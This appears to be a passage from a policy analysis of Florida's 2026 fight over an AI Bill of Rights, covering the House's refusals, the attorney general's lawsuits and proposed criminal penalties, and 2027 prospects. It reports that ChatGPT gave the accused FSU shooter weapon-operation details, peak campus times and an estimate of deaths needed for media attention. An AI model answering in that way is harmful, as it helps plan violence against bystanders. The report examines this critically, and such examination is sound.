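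About an hour before the special session opened, DeSantis released a 30-second video that called the billionaires behind AI "the new digital Epsteins" and asked whether lawmakers would vote for them, according to the Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom*. Perez had held his position since December, so the video cannot explain it, but it would have made a retreat that morning more humiliating.

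In May, DeSantis said in Madison, Florida, that the House had no bill because Perez had "a personal agenda" and had probably told members not to file one. He said he knew of House members who had wanted to act. In a post on 28 April, he had instead blamed House Republicans, saying none of them "could even be bothered to file a bill". Perez's office did not immediately respond to the Florida Phoenix's request for comment.

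The new account is plausible. Representative Rizo had filed HB 1395 in January, so at least one House Republican had been willing to sponsor the policy. But members would not have needed an order to stay quiet in April. Speaker Perez had already let one version of the bill die and controlled where any new one would go, and sponsoring it would have meant siding with a departing governor against him.

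Relations between the two chambers were also bad. In March Caputo described SB 482 as another casualty of tension so severe that budget talks had barely moved. That tension may help explain why the bill died in the regular session, but it explains less about the House's refusal in April, when the Senate passed the House's map on the day it arrived.

Two facts suggest that the feud between DeSantis and Perez was not the only reason for the refusal. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that AI bills also stalled in other Republican-led states while the White House pressed for a national standard. And Albritton supported DeSantis on AI even though he had joined Perez in defying the governor over immigration.

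### Two refusals and a map

DeSantis put three subjects before the House in April, and it took up only one. The table shows how the House would probably have acted if each explanation were the only cause.

| Only cause | AI bill | Vaccine bill | Congressional map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is a federal matter | Refuse | No expectation | No expectation |
| Pressure from the White House, or loyalty to Trump | Refuse or narrow | No expectation | Pass |
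| AI industry money | Refuse | No expectation | No expectation |
| Feud with DeSantis | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| What the House did | Refused | Refused | Passed |

The feud alone does not explain why the House approved the congressional map. The map was DeSantis's own proposal and the original purpose of the session, so a Speaker who wanted only to deny him victories would have blocked it first. Perez may instead have defied the governor whenever doing so hurt House Republicans little, and rejecting a map that could gain their party up to four seats in Congress would have hurt them a lot. This explanation is probably true but hard to test, because almost any pattern of votes would fit it.

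Loyalty to Trump explains both the AI bill and the map, but not the vaccine bill. For months, Perez had given a separate reason for opposing that bill. He was "uncomfortable" with children going to school unvaccinated against diseases such as measles. Many others shared his doubts, and the Senate had passed its vaccine bill in March by only 23 votes to 15. The vaccine refusal is therefore weak evidence of Perez's motives on AI.

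The data center law is also evidence against the feud as the reason for the refusal. It was a DeSantis priority, and the House passed it once members had worked out terms with the White House.

Perez most likely refused because he agreed with Trump about AI, a view he held before any reported call from the White House. Industry money is the explanation with the least evidence. The feud with DeSantis probably mattered most to how Perez refused. The House offered no amendments and held no hearing, even though the parts of the bill on children's chatbot accounts had a fair claim to exemption under Trump's own order. A Speaker on better terms with DeSantis might have offered to pass those parts alone, much as the House had cut down the data center bill seven weeks earlier.

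## What Florida has done without the law

In April 2026, about a week before the House refused the AI Bill of Rights for the second time, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University. On 1 June he also sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026). Uthmeier had to use existing laws, so his cases are a fair guide to what the state can do without the bill.

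### How far existing law goes

Existing law reaches most of the harms the bill addressed, but usually only after someone has suffered.

| Harm | Law already in force | What the bill would have added |
|---|---|---|
| A child opens a chatbot account without a parent's knowledge | Federal privacy law, for children under 13; HB 3, if the service also counts as a social media platform | Parental consent for everyone under 18 |
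| A chatbot encourages a child's suicide | Negligence and product liability suits | Alerts and transcripts for parents who had consented |
| A chatbot passes itself off as human | Consumer protection law, if it deceives customers | A notice at the start and every hour |
| A company sells its users' data | Consumer protection law, if the company had promised not to; the 2023 privacy law, for some very large companies | A ban for AI companies of every size, unless they deidentified the data |
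| An advertiser fakes a celebrity's endorsement | The law on commercial use of a person's likeness | A separate ban for likenesses made with AI |
| A chatbot helps an adult plan a crime | Victims' lawsuits; criminal law, if prosecutors can prove the necessary state of mind | Nothing that bears on the crime |

The widest gap concerns teenagers' accounts, because no rule on parental consent covers a 15-year-old's companion chatbot unless the service falls under HB 3.

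Consumer protection law is more useful against companies that mislead people. *Florida Government Weekly Roundup* (2026) reports that Uthmeier sued Netflix in September, claiming that it had told customers it would not track their data and sell it to advertisers. A similar claim would be harder to make against an AI company that openly says it sells data, because such claims depend on what a company told its customers. The state could still argue that the practice is unfair, which the same law also forbids, but it would have to persuade a court. The bill would have banned the sale, so the state would not have had to prove that it was unfair.

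### The Florida State University investigation

The 2025 shooting killed two people and wounded five, and the man accused of it was exchanging messages with ChatGPT minutes before it began. The Florida Phoenix reported that ChatGPT told him how to operate a shotgun and a Glock handgun, when the campus was busiest and how Florida punishes school shooters. The chatbot also estimated how many deaths would attract national media attention.

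Some of these answers are harmless by themselves. A gun's manual explains how to operate it, and a student might ask about busy times to find parking. But the combination looks like a plan, and the question about deaths should have been alarming even on its own. A company could design a system to detect such a pattern and stop answering, so the exchange is decent evidence of a safety failure.

Proving a crime is harder. Florida treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as if they had committed it, but prosecutors must show that the helper intended the crime to happen. They cannot charge a chatbot, and to convict the company on this basis they would normally have to show that people acting for it had that intent. Probably nobody at OpenAI wanted a shooting. The Florida Phoenix wrote that ChatGPT answered "seemingly without realizing the context." That is a serious criticism of the product,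 but it would help the company's defense in a criminal court.

Manslaughter might be an easier charge. In Florida it can rest on culpable negligence, which means reckless disregard for human life and doesn't require intent to kill. Prosecutors would need evidence that people at the company knew ChatGPT was helping users plan violence and kept it running without reasonable safeguards. Internal test results and records of earlier incidents would probably matter more than the gunman's conversation. The state would also have to show that the answers contributed to the deaths, and OpenAI could reply that the gunman might have found most of the same information with a search engine.

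OpenAI could also raise a First Amendment defense, an issue already in dispute in the federal lawsuit by a victim's widow. A jury may see little value in protecting advice to a gunman, but a judge would have to consider how a conviction would affect every other factual answer about guns or crowds.

Uthmeier was still investigating the company in mid-September, about five months after he announced the case. The *Roundup* reported that by then he had also announced an inquiry into technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes.

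The AI Bill of Rights would have made almost no difference in this case. The accused was too old for its rules on minors. The bot notice would have told him that ChatGPT was not human, and there is no sign that he thought otherwise.

### Lawsuits in place of rules

The June suit against OpenAI followed the approach Uthmeier's office had already taken with social media companies. Over several years, the office had taken action against Meta, Snapchat and TikTok. In September, a suit was pending against Roblox, a gaming platform, over claims that it failed to protect children from sexual predators.

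Suing has some advantages over legislating. The attorney general does not need the House's permission, and he can use subpoenas and court procedure to obtain internal documents that lawmakers rarely see. A judge can also order a company to change its product, but the order would bind only the companies in the case. If Florida won against OpenAI, a small companion app with a few thousand teenage users could carry on as before until the state sued it too, and state lawyers with limited time tend to choose large defendants.

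Lawsuits are also not obviously better for the industry than the bill would have been. CCIA complained that the bill's definitions were vague, but companies now have to guess how a court will apply a general consumer law that does not mention chatbots. The bill would have listed what Florida expected for a child's account, and it might have given AI companies 45 days to correct a mistake.

### Uthmeier's proposal for criminal penalties

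On 8 September Uthmeier said he would ask for new criminal penalties. His proposal differs from the bill in almost every important respect. It would hold a company liable if an AI product it owns, controls or distributes was involved in a crime. According to the *Roundup*, he aimed it at companies with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment and safety settings.

| | AI Bill of Rights | Uthmeier's proposal |
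|---|---|---|
| People it mainly protects | Children and their parents | Victims of crime, whatever their age |
| When the law takes hold | When a child opens an account | When a crime occurs |
| Companies covered | Chatbot platforms, bot operators and AI companies | Companies that own, control or distribute the AI product |
| Kind of case | Civil | Criminal |
| Consequences | Up to $50,000 per violation | Heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor, suspension of activity in Florida |

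The proposal suggests that Uthmeier saw weaknesses in the law he was using against OpenAI. One is probably the need to prove intent, since prosecutors would not have to find a guilty employee if companies were responsible for what their products did. Another is the limited punishment available. The state cannot imprison a company, and Florida's ordinary maximum fine for a first- or second-degree felony is $10,000, although a court can instead set a fine at twice the offender's gain or the victim's loss. A monitor or a suspension would worry a large AI company much more. But Uthmeier was running for election when he made the proposal, so he had reason to announce a tough new law even if the old one was adequate.

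It is unclear how much a chatbot would have to help with a crime before its company could be penalized. WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) describes penalties for companies whose products "aid or abet" crimes. Perry (2026), in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, refers to chatbots that "engage in criminal activity". If legislators used the ordinary legal meaning of aiding and abetting, they would bring back the need to prove intent. "Engage in criminal activity" more naturally describes a program that defrauds people by itself, and might not cover a chatbot that only answered a gunman's questions.

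The word "distributes" is also a problem, because an app store distributes ChatGPT but has no say in how OpenAI trains it. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download controls the design and training, but a user can later remove the safety settings on his own computer. Legislators could address both cases by requiring that every defendant, including a distributor, have practical control, and by defining that term.

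For children, the proposal is a poor substitute for the bill. It might cover some of the worst conversations, because deliberately assisting a suicide is a crime in Florida. But it would do nothing to stop a chatbot from keeping a lonely 14-year-old talking until two in the morning, or to help parents who do not know he has an account.

The proposal also conflicts more directly with the White House's March framework than the AI Bill of Rights did. Uthmeier's main idea is to penalize companies when their products help someone break the law, which the White House wants Congress to stop states from doing. If Congress enacted the framework as written, much of his proposal would probably be unenforceable.

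### The data center law

Florida passed a law in 2026 that makes data centers pay their own utility costs. The law may lower household electricity bills, but it places no duty on chatbot companies toward their users and gives parents no new control over their children's conversations with chatbots.

The law has not ended the argument over data centers either. On 16 November, residents of Auburndale, in central Florida, told their city commission they were worried about a proposed site's noise, water and electricity use, and closeness to schools and homes, according to *Byron Donalds may soon face first big test as Florida governor* (Commander, 2026). Donalds, who had just been elected governor, had promised after his victory that "If a local community says no data center, then no data center." In July, he had also announced a bill in Congress to stop data centers from raising utility costs,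 according to *Florida GOP lawmaker and governor candidate says AI data center legislation* (Brown, 2026).

This issue is politically easier than chatbots because residents can see a proposed building and attend a meeting about it, while a family may not learn that a child is using a chatbot until something has gone wrong.

### The campaign after April

Supporters of the bill kept pressing the House in the week after the special session. WPTV reported that they hoped to revive it in one of two more sessions they expected in 2026, one on the state budget and the other on property taxes. The call for the budget session did not include AI at that point. DeSantis could have added it, as he had in April, but Perez was still Speaker and could have refused a third time.

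Jennifer Mitchell was among the parents who went to Tallahassee. Her son Ian died after recording himself playing Russian roulette, and she blames harmful influence on social media. She is suing Meta, and she argued that AI could make such dangers worse. Her loss gives her good reason to distrust the industry's promises, but it is weaker evidence for this bill, which covered companion chatbots and would not have changed what social media feeds showed teenagers.

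DeSantis continued to criticize the industry through the autumn. In September he still wanted controls on AI, even as Trump called himself the only "guardrail" needed in a post (Turner, 2026, *Trump says he’s the only ‘guardrail’ needed for AI data centers*). The next month he attacked Altman for saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits (Turner, 2026, *DeSantis blasts Sam Altman*).

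DeSantis does not appear to have called another special session on AI. In mid-September, Uthmeier's proposal had no chance of a hearing before the regular session unless someone called a special session. Soule (2026) reports in *Affordability, artificial intelligence and more* that the session legislators expected in November was about Amendment 3, a property tax cut that voters had just approved. A third call on AI while Perez was Speaker would probably have ended like the second. By the time the House had a new Speaker, DeSantis had only seven weeks left in office.

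### Garrison's speech

Sam Garrison became Speaker on 17 November and used his first speech to tell the House to treat AI as urgent, asking members, "Are we AI's tool or is it ours?" He described systems that might improve themselves so quickly that people could no longer understand or control them, and said many in the technology industry expected this within a year or two. "This is not science fiction," he said, according to Focal News' *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026).

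Garrison's position had changed less than Focal News implied when it described the speech as a break with Perez. In January he had predicted that, apart from property taxes, AI would be "probably the biggest area of tension" in the session, according to Jax Today's *Rep. Garrison predicts AI debate as legislative session begins* (2026). In April he had preferred a federal law but left room for the state to act without one, so his more urgent tone in November was consistent with his earlier statements.

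Garrison described a very different danger from those the AI Bill of Rights addressed, and nothing in the bill would have slowed down a system that was improving itself. To prevent that, a state would have to regulate how companies build and test advanced models, which is where the case for federal control is strongest. Garrison could therefore take AI more seriously than Perez did and still conclude that Florida should leave the largest risks to the federal government, though that argument would be harder to make against a rule on parental consent.

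Garrison set up an Advanced Technology & Digital Security Committee, which will oversee the state's technology services and study new technologies such as AI. His 5 November memo to members about new committees did not say who would chair them or sit on them, according to WUWF's *Incoming Florida House speaker recreates committee to eye public corruption* (2026). The new committee makes a hearing more likely, but HB 1395 and SB 2-D both died in a technology subcommittee under Perez. Much depends on whom Garrison appoints as chair and what he tells that person to put on the agenda.

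### Prospects for 2027

The next regular session opens on 2 March 2027. No one appears to have filed a successor to the AI Bill of Rights by early December, though Uthmeier said in September that several lawmakers were interested in his own proposal.

Relations between the chambers should improve. Garrison and the new Senate president, Jim Boyd, both spoke of unity before the election. In *Facing headwinds, Florida GOP leaders prepare for a legislative reset*, Kam (2026) took this as a sign of closer cooperation after two turbulent years. Boyd voted for the AI bill in April, so he is unlikely to block it, but in November he put the cost of living first. Legislators also have to deal with Amendment 3, which Garrison expects to cost local governments $12 billion. He called it the state's biggest fiscal challenge in a generation, and it could easily take time away from chatbot legislation.

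Christine Hunschofsky, who filed the stricter chatbot bill HB 659, now leads the House Democrats. Her predecessor, Fentrice Driskell, had shared Perez's worry about a patchwork of state laws. Hunschofsky's caucus has 50 members, up from 33 at the start of 2026. If all of them supported a chatbot bill, it would need 11 Republican votes for a majority of the full House, but Garrison would still have to let it reach the floor.

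House leaders have proposed an earlier deadline for bills and a change that would let members rewrite and pass a bill on the same day, Focal News reported. The earlier deadline could make it easier to turn away a late proposal, as Perez did in April, so a sponsor would be wise to file early. The same-day change would let leaders move quickly on a bill they wanted.

Any bill would go to Donalds, who takes office on 5 January (Commander, 2026, *How Byron Donalds Could Change Florida Compared to Ron DeSantis*). His views on chatbots are harder to judge than his promise on data centers. Latin Times reported that in June, on the day Uthmeier sued OpenAI, he broke with Trump over who should regulate AI. This suggests he sees some role for the states, but part of his campaign's advertising came from groups on both sides of the issue. If he signed a bill with SB 482's 1 July starting date, Florida's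 rules would take effect a year later than the Senate had planned.
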